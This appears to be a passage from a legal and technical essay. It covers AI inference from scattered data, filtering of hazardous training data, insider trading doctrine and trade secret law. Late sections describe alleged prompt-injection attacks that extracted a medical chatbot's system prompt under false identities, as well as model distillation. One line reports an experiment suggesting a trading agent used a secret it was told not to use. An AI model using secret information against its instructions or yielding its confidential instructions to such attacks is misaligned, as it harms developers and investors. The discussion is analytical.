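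The models did this without writing out any intermediate reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even where putting the same examples in the prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

A few distances determine a point on a map, much as two totals determine a salary. A developer who searched the examples for the word "Paris" would have found nothing to remove.

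In later experiments, models have combined facts learned at different times. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), the researchers trained GPT-4o on the names of fictional chatbots and descriptions of how each behaved, with no sample conversations. They then showed it replies typical of one chatbot, and in at least some cases it could identify which chatbot had written them. The paper also cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable in training than from unreliable ones. So a document can affect what a model concludes from other documents, which makes the effect of removing it harder to predict.

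These experiments are artificial, since every fine-tuning example points toward the same hidden fact. In ordinary training data, the clues lie among billions of unrelated documents, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest more realistic tests. But GPT-4 is far behind current models. If the ability grows with general capability, as the comparison with GPT-3.5 suggests, the failures of 2024 are weak evidence that newer models would also fail.

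### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers have a practical reason to leave some subjects out of a model's training data. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which often removes safeguards that the developer added at the end of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether leaving out dangerous material from the start works better. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about a hazardous area of biology.

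Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the hazardous subject and had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards had. Combining filtering with safeguards added after training gave the strongest resistance.

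Filtering in several stages removes fewer harmless documents than single-stage filtering, and it generally did less damage to the models' general knowledge. But it was slightly worse at keeping out the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering therefore works well when someone asks a small model for material that was left out of its training data. There is less reason to trust it against a model that can infer the missing material, because the tests used small models, which are weak at such reasoning, and mostly measured what the models knew. A developer could filter out every document that might contribute to a dangerous conclusion, but in biology that would include a large part of the ordinary textbooks. The database designers had the same problem with their overlap rule, which stopped the trackers by making the database useless.

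Filtering also didn't stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. The agent in the previous section that identified Hacker News users had web search, and a filtered model with the same tool could look up anything its developers had removed that was still online.

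## When is trading on an inference insider trading?

In the United States, an investor who works out from hints such as registry edits and job postings that a drug trial has failed may usually trade on that conclusion before the company announces the result. The main exceptions are cases where the investor, or someone who gave the investor information, deceived a person they owed loyalty to.

### The duty to disclose or abstain

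No federal statute expressly bans insider trading, as Axelrod and Engelmyer note in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*. Courts derived the offense from the general ban on fraud in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The government must therefore show deception, and silence in a sale counts as deception only if the silent party had a duty to speak. In *Cady, Roberts* (1961), the SEC decided that corporate insiders have such a duty to their shareholders. An insider who knows something material must disclose it before trading or abstain. Since insiders are rarely free to publish company secrets, they usually have to abstain.

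The courts that convicted the printer Chiarella had extended this duty to him. In effect, the trial judge told the jury that Chiarella owed a duty to everyone in the market. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to recognize such a duty without clear evidence that Congress wanted one. It wrote that neither Congress nor the SEC had ever adopted a "parity-of-information rule", and federal law even let a company planning a takeover buy up to 5% of its target's shares before announcing the bid. So someone can legally trade on MNPI if no relationship of trust prevents it.

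In *Dirks*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached a duty by disclosing the information and the recipient knows, or has reason to know, about the breach. Whether the disclosure is a breach depends on whether the insider gains personally from it. The gain can be money, a reputation that will bring in future earnings, or the satisfaction of making a gift to a relative or friend who trades. In 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation FD, which generally requires a company that gives material news to analysts to give it to the public as well. The rule applies to companies and did not change the test for the recipient's liability.

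*O'Hagan* extended insider trading liability to people who owe the shareholders no duty but betray whoever entrusted them with the information by trading on it. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was preparing a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. The U.S. Supreme Court compared this to embezzlement, because a company has a right to exclusive use of its confidential information. The fraud lies in pretending to be loyal to the source, so a person who tells the source that he plans to trade does not commit this fraud, though he may break other laws.

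The mosaic theory is an argument that none of the nonpublic pieces an analyst used was material by itself. *Dirks* appears to accept that argument, but it cannot help a trader who used a piece that was material and nonpublic on its own. The theory also has a poor record as a defense at trial. Axelrod and Engelmyer list Raj Rajaratnam, Rajat Gupta and Doug Whitman among the well-known defendants for whom it failed.

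### Applying the rules to the failed drug trial

If the company's statistician passes the result to a friend at the fund, this is an ordinary illegal tip. Giving the result to a friend meets the personal-benefit requirement, and the friend almost certainly knows that the result was confidential.

An intruder who copies the results file fits the doctrine poorly because he owes the company no loyalty to betray. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a federal appeals court held that hacking can still be deceptive if the hacker lies to get in, for example by posing as an authorized user. The court doubted that exploiting a weakness in the software would be deception rather than just theft. Computer crime laws would apply in both cases.

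The fund may sell if it infers the failure only from the registry, the job postings and the shipping records. It owes the company's shareholders no duty, and nobody breached a duty by giving it information. This holds even if its system predicts the failure with certainty and the share price is sure to collapse.

The leaked calendar of the safety board is a harder case. The company had let the contractor who leaked it into its confidential business, and *Dirks* treats such outsiders much like insiders. If the contractor leaked it for personal benefit and the fund knew, the fund's best remaining argument is that the calendar was immaterial. Michael, Griswold and colleagues warn in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* that reasonable people disagree about what is material, but news of an emergency meeting about a company's most important drug probably is material.

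Suppose, though, that the contractor had leaked only the catering orders for the board's meetings. Information is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a reasonable investor would not care about catering orders. A model that had processed enough of them might still learn that an unscheduled order on a Sunday tends to precede bad news. Better models therefore widen the range of leaked details that are legally immaterial but useful for trading. Courts could instead judge materiality by how valuable a detail was to someone with the fund's model, but an analyst could then no longer tell in advance which details she was free to use.

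### The executive who deduced the Equifax breach

In 2017 Jun Ying was a senior technology executive at Equifax, a company that keeps credit records on most American adults. Intruders had stolen many of those records, but nobody had told Ying. His superiors asked his team to help with "Project Sparta", which they described as work on a client's data breach. When he was reluctant to lend his staff, his boss ordered him to, without explaining why. Ying texted a subordinate that "We may be the one breached" and that he was starting to put two and two together. He then sold all his shares, which saved him about $117,000.

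In 2018, Elie Mystal objected on the legal news site Above the Law that the law restricts "material information, not material inference". Mystal argued that Ying had a bad feeling and could not have known how right he was. No court had to rule on the objection, because Ying pleaded guilty in 2019. A judge sentenced him to four months in prison.

The objection is weak on these facts. Ying got every important clue through his job, and as an insider he owed Equifax's shareholders the duty to disclose or abstain. Someone who read only the newspapers could not have made the same deduction. His uncertainty doesn't help him much. Under *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, and even a moderate chance of a breach at a credit bureau would worry an investor.

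Mystal made a better point about where the line falls by quoting the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who observed that executives always know things shareholders would like to know, such as whether the chief financial officer looks shifty when asked about revenue. The law lets them trade anyway for much of the year, which Levine called "mostly a polite fiction". That fiction is easier to maintain when executives have only vague impressions. If an executive gave an AI system a year of routine internal email and got back an accurate forecast of the quarter's earnings, a court would probably treat the forecast as MNPI, even though no single email was MNPI on its own.

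### Panuwat and the shares of another company

In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, who worked for the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was close to buying it. He bought call options on Incyte, another drug company, instead of trading Medivation's shares. The options would pay off only if Incyte's share price soon rose past a fixed level. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Jury Returns Verdict Finding Defendant Matthew Panuwat Liable for Insider Trading*, the SEC alleged that he placed the order within minutes of hearing the news. When Pfizer and Medivation announced the deal a few days later, Incyte's shares rose by about 8%, and he made just over $107,000.

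Panuwat had one secret about his own employer, and the SEC argued that he inferred from it how the share price of Incyte, a similar company, would change. Nobody had given him any information about Incyte itself. Lawyers call trading on an inference like this shadow trading, and his was the first such case the SEC brought.

The trial was largely about whether that inference was sound and whether Panuwat had made it. *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*, Law360's chronology of the case, reports that an SEC expert testified that news of Medivation's sale would be expected to raise Incyte's share price. It also reports a co-worker's testimony that the companies weren't competitors and that there was no reason for their shares to rise together. Panuwat said in recorded testimony that he couldn't recall why he had bought the options, and later told the jury that he had not relied on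 confidential information.

The jury found him liable on April 5, 2024. Judge William Orrick denied him a new trial that September and ordered him to pay $321,197.40, three times his profit and the most the law allows. The judge also prohibited future violations but declined to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to the law firm Freshfields. The case was civil, and the Justice Department did not prosecute.

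The legal difficulty is identifying the source of Panuwat's duty not to trade in Incyte. The SEC relied mainly on Medivation's insider trading policy, which covered the securities of "another publicly traded company," including collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte was none of these. Judge Orrick held that the word "including" introduced examples, not a complete list. He also accepted a broader duty under the law of agency, which forbids employees to exploit an employer's confidential information for themselves. The SEC did not have to prove that Panuwat knew Medivation had prohibited the trades. According to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*, the judge thought such a requirement would largely defeat the purpose of the duty.

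Panuwat told the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit that the policy permitted his trades, which would mean he had no duty to breach and deceived no one. Three judges heard the appeal on June 11, 2026, and Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes them as divided. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the text clearly favored Panuwat. He asked whether a written policy would override the general duty that comes with being trusted with a secret. He also said that if the instructions had allowed the jury to reach its verdict on a legally wrong theory, the case would have to go back for a new trial, since nobody could know which theory the jury had relied on.

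Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, however, doubted that evidence about how the policy was drafted would have helped Panuwat, because it would have shown that the drafters chose their words deliberately. She also suggested that the verdict could survive a faulty instruction if there was any evidence that the companies competed. The law firm Akin expects that the most Panuwat can win is a new trial. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

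Much of the appeal therefore depends on how one company worded a policy. If the policy is decisive and the judges read it as Panuwat does, an employer could leave its staff free to profit from inferences about other companies by writing a narrow policy. Employers would also have to think about far more companies than Medivation listed, because an AI system that knows of a coming takeover could rank thousands of shares by how strongly they would react, including some whose connection to the deal no compliance officer would notice.

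### Following the analysis and not the secret

Panuwat also argued that being exposed to the news did not prove he had used it. According to HSF Kramer's *SEC Secures Jury Verdict in Shadow Insider Trading Trial* (2024), the trial court acknowledged that courts within the Ninth Circuit disagree about whether the SEC must prove that a defendant used the information. Courts across the country are also divided, and the Supreme Court has never resolved the question.

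In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the defendant said public information had drawn him to the stocks and the tips were not the reason he traded. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, held that the government needed to prove only that he knowingly possessed the tips when he traded. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *SEC v. Adler* (1998) and required proof that the insider used the information. But it allowed a strong inference of use when an insider trades while holding material nonpublic information, which the insider can try to rebut. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit also required proof of use in *United States v. Smith*, but it refused to let prosecutors rely on *Adler*'s inference because the case was criminal.

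The SEC tried to settle the matter in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, which says a person trades "on the basis of" information if they are aware of it when trading. Axelrod and Engelmyer report that some appeals courts have not followed the rule and still require that the trader used the information. They think more courts may do the same now that the Supreme Court has ended, in 2024, the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

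Axelrod and Engelmyer are concerned about a defense that AI makes easy to prepare. Suppose the statistician's friend hears that the drug trial failed and then asks a chatbot whether the company's shares look overpriced. The chatbot writes a careful memo that cites the registry edits and recommends selling, and he sells. The memo hardly helps him where knowingly possessing the tip is enough for liability, but where the government must prove that he used the tip, he can say that he followed the memo and would have sold anyway. Axelrod and Engelmyer admit that he could have done something similar with Google searches ten years ago, but a chatbot gives him a much more coherent reason to trade, which they believe might be enough to create reasonable doubt.

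The defense has an obvious weakness, however, because the friend must also explain why he asked about that company on that day, and the true reason is that he had received the tip. Even if the chatbot inferred everything in the memo from public records, the tip led him to request it. A chatbot can also argue plausibly for many trades, and its logs may record how many times the friend asked before it recommended the one he wanted.

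The same defense is much stronger for a fund whose system had recommended the sale before anyone there heard the tip. The fund would need reliable, dated records of what the system recommended and which data the system had at the time. If the fund had also committed to the sale before hearing the tip, Rule 10b5-1 may protect it even where awareness is the test, because the rule exempts trades made under a qualifying contract, instruction or written plan that predates the trader's knowledge.

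### Models that have absorbed secrets

A trading model may also have material nonpublic information (MNPI) in its training data or in a database it can search. Michael and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, found no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model as of mid-2026. They recommend asking whether people designed a system that foreseeably lets MNPI influence its trades, so that no one has to decide what a model "knows". An employee who knowingly feeds confidential merger files to a trading model has the relevant knowledge, and a court may attribute that knowledge to the firm.

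Under Rule 10b5-1, a firm can defend a trade by showing that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the inside information and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent its misuse. This defense is hard to apply when a model picked the trade, because it is unclear which individual made the decision. The engineer who assembled the data may know about the merger files but not the trade, and the manager who approved the trade may not know about the files.

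The SEC can act more easily against brokers and investment advisers, who must maintain policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of MNPI. A firm can violate that requirement even if nobody trades. A 2023 British experiment with an AI trading agent suggested that telling a model not to use a secret may not be enough. Michael and colleagues suggest storing restricted data separately, limiting which models can reach it, and keeping records that compliance staff can review. They also warn about agents that work on several deals and save what they learn in a shared store, because a model could combine confidential facts from different clients to infer something that none of them disclosed.

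Suppose an investment bank trains a model on ten years of confidential merger files, all for deals that have since become public. The individual facts are out of date and mostly immaterial, but the model may have learned how companies behave in the weeks before a bid, and it could use that pattern to identify the next target from public records. If the bank trades on that prediction, a prosecutor would struggle to identify any material nonpublic information (MNPI) behind the trade, because the new target and its bidder have told the bank nothing. The old clients might have a better claim, since some confidentiality agreements forbid using deal information for any financial benefit. But they would still have to show that their files affected the model's prediction, which is hard to trace.

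### The European approach

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 does not require a breach of duty. Article 7 defines inside information as precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to an issuer or a financial instrument and would probably affect prices significantly if it became public. Information is precise if it is specific enough to support a conclusion about its possible effect on prices. Article 14 prohibits insider dealing, which Article 8 defines as using inside information to trade. The definition covers company insiders, anyone who obtained the information through their work or through crime, and anyone else who knows or ought to know that it is inside information. It would clearly cover both the printer and the hacker.

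These provisions come close to a content rule. Read literally, they might cover the fund's clean inference, since the information that the trial failed is precise, nonpublic and important to the share price. The regulation's recital 28 makes that reading unlikely. Under it, research and estimates based on public data should "not per se be regarded as inside information", and trading on them is not by itself use of inside information. European law therefore in effect makes an exception for clean sources, which would not cover a fund that relied on the leaked calendar.

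The exception appears in a recital, which guides courts in interpreting a regulation but is not itself a binding rule, and the qualifier "per se" means that research based on public data can sometimes be inside information. Recital 28 adds that research may qualify if the market routinely expects its publication and it helps to set prices, or if it gives the views of a recognized commentator. If the fund became famous for its forecasts, a clerk who bought or sold shares just before it published one could be liable, even though the forecast came entirely from public records.

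A European court would face simpler questions about Panuwat's trades. It would ask whether Pfizer's plan to buy Medivation related at least indirectly to Incyte, and whether the news was likely to move Incyte's price significantly. The later 8% rise in Incyte's price would be useful evidence that it was. The wording of Medivation's policy would matter far less, because liability there does not depend on a duty to Medivation.

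Article 8 does require use, but in *Spector Photo Group* (2009) the EU's Court of Justice held that an insider who trades while holding inside information is presumed to have used it, unless he shows otherwise. The case was decided under an earlier directive, and the regulation keeps the presumption. The statistician's friend would therefore have to convince a court that the chatbot's memo was the real reason for his sale.

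### Is it fair to trade against a better model?

Both systems let the fund with the best model profit from what it works out. The government's lawyer in *O'Hagan* gave the usual justification when he told the U.S. Supreme Court that "Markets thrive on legitimate efforts to acquire, analyze, and use information". The SEC has acknowledged that analysts' work makes prices more accurate and so benefits all investors. If the fund sells as soon as it infers that the trial failed, the price starts to fall before the announcement, and people who buy in the meantime overpay by less.

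The person who buys directly from the fund is still worse off, and other traders can be too. Dealers who often trade with better-informed customers protect themselves by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, and everyone who trades with them pays for the wider gap. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiarella*, Chief Justice Burger quoted a congressional report on the goal of keeping share dealing free of "undue preferences or advantages among investors". The retired schoolteacher can open the same registry as the fund, but she may have no access to the card-spending records or satellite images that funds buy.

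But this reply applies to any skilled analyst, and the Supreme Court has refused to treat superior information as fraud. AI might still make the problem larger. If a handful of firms could infer most company news before its release, research might stop paying for everyone else, leaving fewer people to correct those firms' mistakes. The drug company will also announce the failure within weeks anyway, so the fund may earn far more from knowing early than the market gains from a slightly earlier price change. On the other hand, cheap chatbots give the schoolteacher analysis she could never have afforded before.

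Insider trading law is poorly suited to fixing this, because the fund has deceived nobody. Faster disclosure would help more, since an inference about a secret loses its trading value once the company publishes the fact. The Market Abuse Regulation already requires companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, with some permitted delays. US law requires prompt reports of specified events but imposes no general duty to announce material news at once.

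## When is a trade secret stolen, and when is it worked out?

Trade secret law lets a rival drug maker act on the failure of the drug trial if it worked out the result itself. The case is harder if the rival stole the result but could have worked it out. Federal and California law appear to treat that case differently, and the difference matters more as AI makes secrets easier to infer.

### What makes something a trade secret

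Most US trade secret cases rest on two similar laws. Almost every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, and since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let owners sue under federal law. In *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, Graves (2025) lists four conditions that information must meet to be a trade secret under both. The owner must take reasonable measures to protect it, and its secrecy must give it some value to competitors. It must not be generally known, and it must not be readily ascertainable, that is, obtainable lawfully without significant difficulty, effort or expense.

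The owner must then show misappropriation, for example that someone acquired the secret by improper means. The federal definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. It excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition.

Besides commercial ethics, *Kewanee* gave a reason based on patent law for tolerating honest discovery. A patent excludes even people who later invent the same thing on their own, but it expires, and its owner must publish the invention. A trade secret can last forever without being published. The Supreme Court let states protect trade secrets alongside the federal patent system partly because that protection was much weaker, comparing patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve. A state that banned working out secrets would in effect grant permanent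 patents on unpublished inventions. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Court struck down a Florida law that came close to this by banning a cheap way to copy unpatented boat hulls, making a mold from a finished hull.

### Improper means without theft or trespass

Some ways of discovering a trade secret are improper even though they break no other law. The leading case is *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970). Two photographers flew over a DuPont plant under construction in Texas and took pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures could reveal a secret process for making methanol. The photographers had not trespassed and owed DuPont no duty of secrecy. A federal appeals court held that DuPont still had a valid claim against them.

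The court stressed that a temporary roof would have been an enormous expense to prevent "nothing more than a school boy's trick". Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, reads the decision as suggesting that a lawful method may be improper if guarding against it costs too much. He finds the reasoning questionable, since aerial photography was already common and the photographers could have taken their pictures from an adjacent building without liability.

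*Compulife Software v. Newman* applied the same idea to automated collection. Compulife had built a database of life insurers' rates from public information. It sold access to insurance agents and ran a website where anyone could get a free quote. Competitors hired a hacker whose bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, covering every combination of customer characteristics in two zip codes. The competitors used the quotes to build a partial copy of the database. The trial court found nothing improper, because the website was open to the public.

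The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed in 2020. It reasoned that Compulife had implicitly let the world take as many quotes "as is humanly possible", and that a robot can take more than any human practically could. The court left open whether this particular scraping was improper, but in 2024 it upheld a finding that the scraping was improper. One of the defendants then asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether something people may lawfully do by hand becomes unlawful when a robot does it, according to *Readily Ascertainable*, a bulletin from the law firm WilmerHale. In early 2025, WilmerHale reported that the Court had denied two petitions about the scope of the federal act, apparently including this one.

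A broad reading of *Compulife* would put AI inference in general at legal risk, because the investment fund's system also reads far more than any analyst could. But the bot rebuilt one company's database from that company's own website, while the fund's system combines records from several sources into a conclusion that appears in none of them. Sprankling relies on this difference. He expects courts to accept AI as a proper means of discovery, and he thinks *Christopher* would probably be decided differently now that anyone can look at satellite photographs of the whole country. He also assumes that developers mostly gathered training data without violating licenses, which many publishers would dispute.

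The reasoning about cost in *Christopher* would instead favor the drug company. The company cannot cheaply hide its registry edits, and the law requires it to make them. If a method were improper whenever guarding against it was expensive, the company could sue people for reading a registry meant for the public to read. Courts are unlikely to allow that, so *Christopher* is probably a poor guide to inferences from records that the law makes public.

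### The engineers who took Comet's files

In February 2018, Christopher Mason and two other senior engineers left Comet Technologies to work for XP Power, a competitor. Both companies make radio-frequency power equipment for manufacturing computer chips. The engineers took thousands of confidential files, and within nine days they had delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new products. The Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) describes how Mason, while still at Comet, had offered XP's headhunter a "crew" and a "turnkey" design, meaning one that was already done. The headhunter recorded the call and sent the recording to XP's chief executive.

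Comet sued under federal and California law, but several days into the trial it dropped the California claims to simplify the case. The judge had planned to tell the jury that XP must prove the secrets were readily ascertainable, which is the rule in California. The federal act instead requires the owner to prove that its secrets were *not* readily ascertainable. XP pointed this out, and Comet replied that the whole instruction should be removed, but the judge left it unchanged.

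The jury found that XP had misappropriated three secrets. It awarded Comet $20 million for the research costs that XP had avoided and another $20 million in punitive damages. The judge added more than $17 million in attorney fees and permanently barred XP from using the secrets.

On July 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial on the three secrets. All three judges agreed that the instruction was wrong but disagreed about whether it had affected the verdict. In its closing argument, Comet had said that XP "kept going back to the Comet documents" and had never looked for the information in public. Judge David Hamilton, writing for the majority, treated this as irrelevant because the jury had to decide what XP or others could have reverse-engineered, and it could not determine that from what XP actually did.

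XP's expert testified that anyone could open up competing products and measure the parts, and that other companies' patents and product bulletins disclosed significant parts of the secrets. Comet cross-examined him mostly about the theft. Comet's witnesses said that outsiders could not have learned details such as how much units vary in manufacturing. The majority thought a jury had to resolve that conflict. The majority also could not tell how much of the $20 million reflected information that was easy to get, because Comet had asked for one total per secret.

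Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, noting that the stolen files included test results, calibration data and drawings of every part, including the screws, and that XP's expert had never testified that a competitor could get all that by opening a box. He also pointed out that the burden of proof decides a case only if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. His seems the better reading of the evidence about the files, although it does less to solve the problem with the damages.

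Bumatay was less convincing when he argued that the jury had already settled the matter by finding the secrets valuable because they were secret. The majority answered that the statute requires both value and difficulty of discovery. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor, likewise argues in *The Value in Secrecy* (2022) that value derived from secrecy is a separate requirement. Information can be secret and still have no value, as with the combination to an empty safe.

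In September 2026, Comet asked the U.S. Supreme Court for more time to petition, until November 2. It is unclear whether it then filed. Comet Technologies' *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) raises only the question of which side must show on appeal whether a mistaken instruction was harmless, so the rule about readily ascertainable secrets would probably stand even if Comet won.

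### Could have, or did?

Under the federal rule, information that competitors could readily have worked out is not a trade secret, so even someone who stole it has not misappropriated one. The Ninth Circuit contrasts this with California law, which it reads as allowing the defense only if the defendant actually got the information lawfully. An engineer who copied her employer's list of suppliers could not escape liability there by showing that the same names were in a trade directory; she would have to show that she had used the directory.

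The contrast is less settled than the opinion suggests. Comet had dropped its California claims, so the court did not need to decide what California law requires. Graves traces the confusion to 1984, when California's legislature left ready ascertainability out of its definition of a trade secret. A state bar report had warned that defendants in almost every case would argue they could have found the secret in a literature search. The American Electronics Association objected that a valve anyone could take apart and analyze in three minutes might become a trade secret. As a compromise, defendants were allowed to raise ready ascertainability as a defense.

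A California appeals court suggested in *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991) that such defendants must show that their knowledge came from public sources. The committee that writes the state's standard jury instructions rejected that requirement, and Graves agrees. He argues that a defendant who used public sources has shown independent derivation, which California already protects separately. On his reading, California law only shifts the burden of proof, and even a thief could argue that the information was easy to find.

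Some practitioners prefer California law as the Ninth Circuit described it. Law360's *9th Circ. Ruling Exposes A Flaw In Federal Trade Secrets Law* (2026) complains that federal plaintiffs must now prove an "opaque, hypothetical element", whereas California courts look at what actually happened. IPWatchdog's *Reverse Engineering, ‘Readily Ascertainable’, and the Burden of Proof* (2026) advises lawyers to think carefully before dropping California claims to streamline a trial.

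### When working things out becomes cheap

Courts have often held that information is not readily ascertainable because finding it would be tedious. In *United States v. Sing* (2016), a criminal case that Graves cites, a person with a multimeter, an ordinary tool for testing circuits, could in theory have worked out the secret circuit diagrams. The court held that the diagrams were not readily ascertainable, because tracing thousands of connections would have been incredibly tedious. In another case, a court protected a customer list that a fireworks company had built through hundreds of hours of cold calls. Sprankling thinks an AI system could now compile such a list quickly. He expects courts to start treating information as readily ascertainable if AI can easily find it, which would end protection for some customer lists, prices and business methods, and perhaps for the Coca-Cola formula.

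How far this goes depends on what courts mean by "readily". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law, a secret is not readily ascertainable merely because someone could in theory reconstruct it from scattered published references. Sprankling regards that as a rule for human readers, who would need a lot of time to find the references. Graves would ask whether someone could easily collect the information from several public sources, and whether people in the field would reasonably recognize that those sources together disclose it. That test would protect the failed drug trial for now, if few people in the industry would recognize the failure from registry edits and job postings. Once every drug company bought software that could recognize it, the same records would probably count as disclosing it.

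Under the federal rule, a thief could use AI to defend itself in court. The company that stole the trial result could hire an expert to give a model the public records and show the jury that the model infers from them that the trial failed. Under *Comet*, the jury could consider this demonstration even if nobody at the accused company had ever used a model, and the drug company would have to prove that the inference was difficult.

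Such demonstrations deserve suspicion. The trial judge in *Comet* told the jury that the information had to be secret when XP took it, so what a system released in 2026 can work out is poor evidence of what competitors could readily have learned in 2018. An expert who knows the answer can also write a prompt that leads to it, and a newer model may draw on documents that disclosed the secret after it was taken. A fairer test would use the records and tools available at the time of the theft, and a prompt written by someone who had not been told the answer.

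An inference may also reveal less than the thief took. If a model puts the chance that the trial failed at 80%, outsiders still have only a good guess, and a court could reasonably hold that a fact they can only guess is not "ascertainable". Even if anyone can infer that the trial failed, the stolen results file would also show which doses the company tried and what happened to each patient. The thief would still be liable for taking those details, just as Comet's calibration data may remain secret even if the shape of its products does not.

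If California requires actual lawful discovery, easy inference helps a thief much less there. The company that stole the trial result would remain liable even if any chatbot could have inferred it. But it could steal the file and then have a model derive the result from public records, much like the statistician's friend with his memo. The case would then depend on whether anyone could prove that the model, or the person who prompted it, had used the stolen file.

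On this reading, California's rule is therefore better at deterring theft as AI improves, but it is harder on honest employees. Graves is concerned about a scientist who changes jobs and uses methods common in her field. Her old employer lists the features her new design shares with its own, leaves out the differences, and calls the shared features a secret. Graves calls this a "gerrymandered" claim. Under federal law, she can answer that anyone could have assembled those features from published work. If she had to show that she had done so herself, she would need records of where she learned things, which few people keep.

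Cheap inference would also reduce what thieves have to pay. Comet measured XP's gain by what Comet had spent on research. A future defendant could argue that AI would have done the same research for a tenth of the price, so the defendant avoided much less cost. Judge Hamilton wrote in a concurrence that avoided cost and value are different things, and gave the example of Coca-Cola's inventor, who perfected the formula in a few months. He would let owners collect avoided costs and also get an injunction, because otherwise a thief could in effect buy a license for the price of honest research, and that price would fall if AI made the research cheaper.

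Someone who infers a secret lawfully may also publish it, which ends the protection for everyone. Sprankling imagines a man who uses AI to work out the Coca-Cola formula, has no way to sell a soft drink, and threatens to release the formula unless the company pays him. Many states would treat this as extortion, but others might not, and trade secret law does not prohibit it.

### Getting a chatbot to reveal its instructions

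AI products can also contain secrets, such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user asks anything. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, sued two competitors in 2025, first Pathway Medical and then Doximity. It alleged that people working for them had posed as medical professionals to get access, then typed messages designed to make the model disclose its system prompt and other confidential details. Engineers call this technique prompt injection.

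A defendant in such a case can argue that this is reverse engineering, because it used the product in the ordinary way, by typing questions and getting answers. It can also argue that if one well-chosen sentence extracts the whole system prompt, the prompt was readily ascertainable and the developer had not taken reasonable measures to protect it.

The developer can reply that reverse engineering means studying a product obtained fairly. The federal act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and a competitor who uses a false medical identity has misrepresented itself. The developer can also compare the injected message to the bot in *Compulife*, since a public text box for medical questions does not invite people to take everything behind it.

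The false identity is the much stronger ground. If a real doctor with her own account typed the same sentence out of curiosity, the developer would have to argue that the sentence itself was improper, and a plain request for the instructions is hard to call deceptive. A message that pretends to come from the developer's own engineers is closer to a lie, although it deceives only software. A rival who read a few hundred answers and wrote a system prompt that produced similar ones would have the best defense, because the rival would have inferred the prompt from the product's behavior and copied nothing.

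### Distillation and the terms of service

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a competitor's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The competitor's weights, the numbers that determine how its model behaves, never leave its servers.

Distillation looks like reverse engineering because the developer starts with a product on sale and works backward. But Graves describes reverse engineering as making an educated guess about how a product was manufactured, and a company can train a new model to give the same answers without learning how the old one was built. So a trade secret plaintiff first has to say which secret the defendant acquired. The weights are an obvious secret, but the defendant doesn't have them, and each answer went to a customer who was entitled to read it.

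The plaintiff's best reply is probably *Compulife*. Each insurance quote in that case was public, but the competitors were still liable for taking enough of them to reconstruct part of a secret database. A developer could similarly argue that millions of answers reconstruct the valuable part of its model. The analogy is imperfect because the quotes came from stored data, whereas a model composes its answers on request. A court might still accept it if the defendant had opened thousands of accounts under false names, since the defendant would then have used misrepresentation as well as collecting answers on a large scale.

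Most developers therefore rely on their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, prohibit customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A customer who does so anyway has probably broken a contract, but it is less clear that they have used improper means. Sprankling writes that if Compulife's website had required visitors to accept a ban on scraping, scraping it would clearly have been improper. The federal definition of improper means is narrower than that suggests. It covers breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", and a promise not to train a competing model is not a promise to keep anything secret. It also excludes reverse engineering, with no exception for people who promised not to do it. California's statute provides only that reverse engineering "alone" is not improper, which leaves more room to argue that it is improper when combined with a broken promise.

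The choice between contract and trade secret law matters because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a million answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has broken no contract. Trade secret law can reach a stranger who knew that the material came from someone who had used improper means, so developers would benefit considerably if courts treated a breach of their terms as misappropriation. But any company could then ban people from studying its product by adding a sentence to its terms, which would remove much of the freedom to reverse engineer that the Court described in *Kewanee*.

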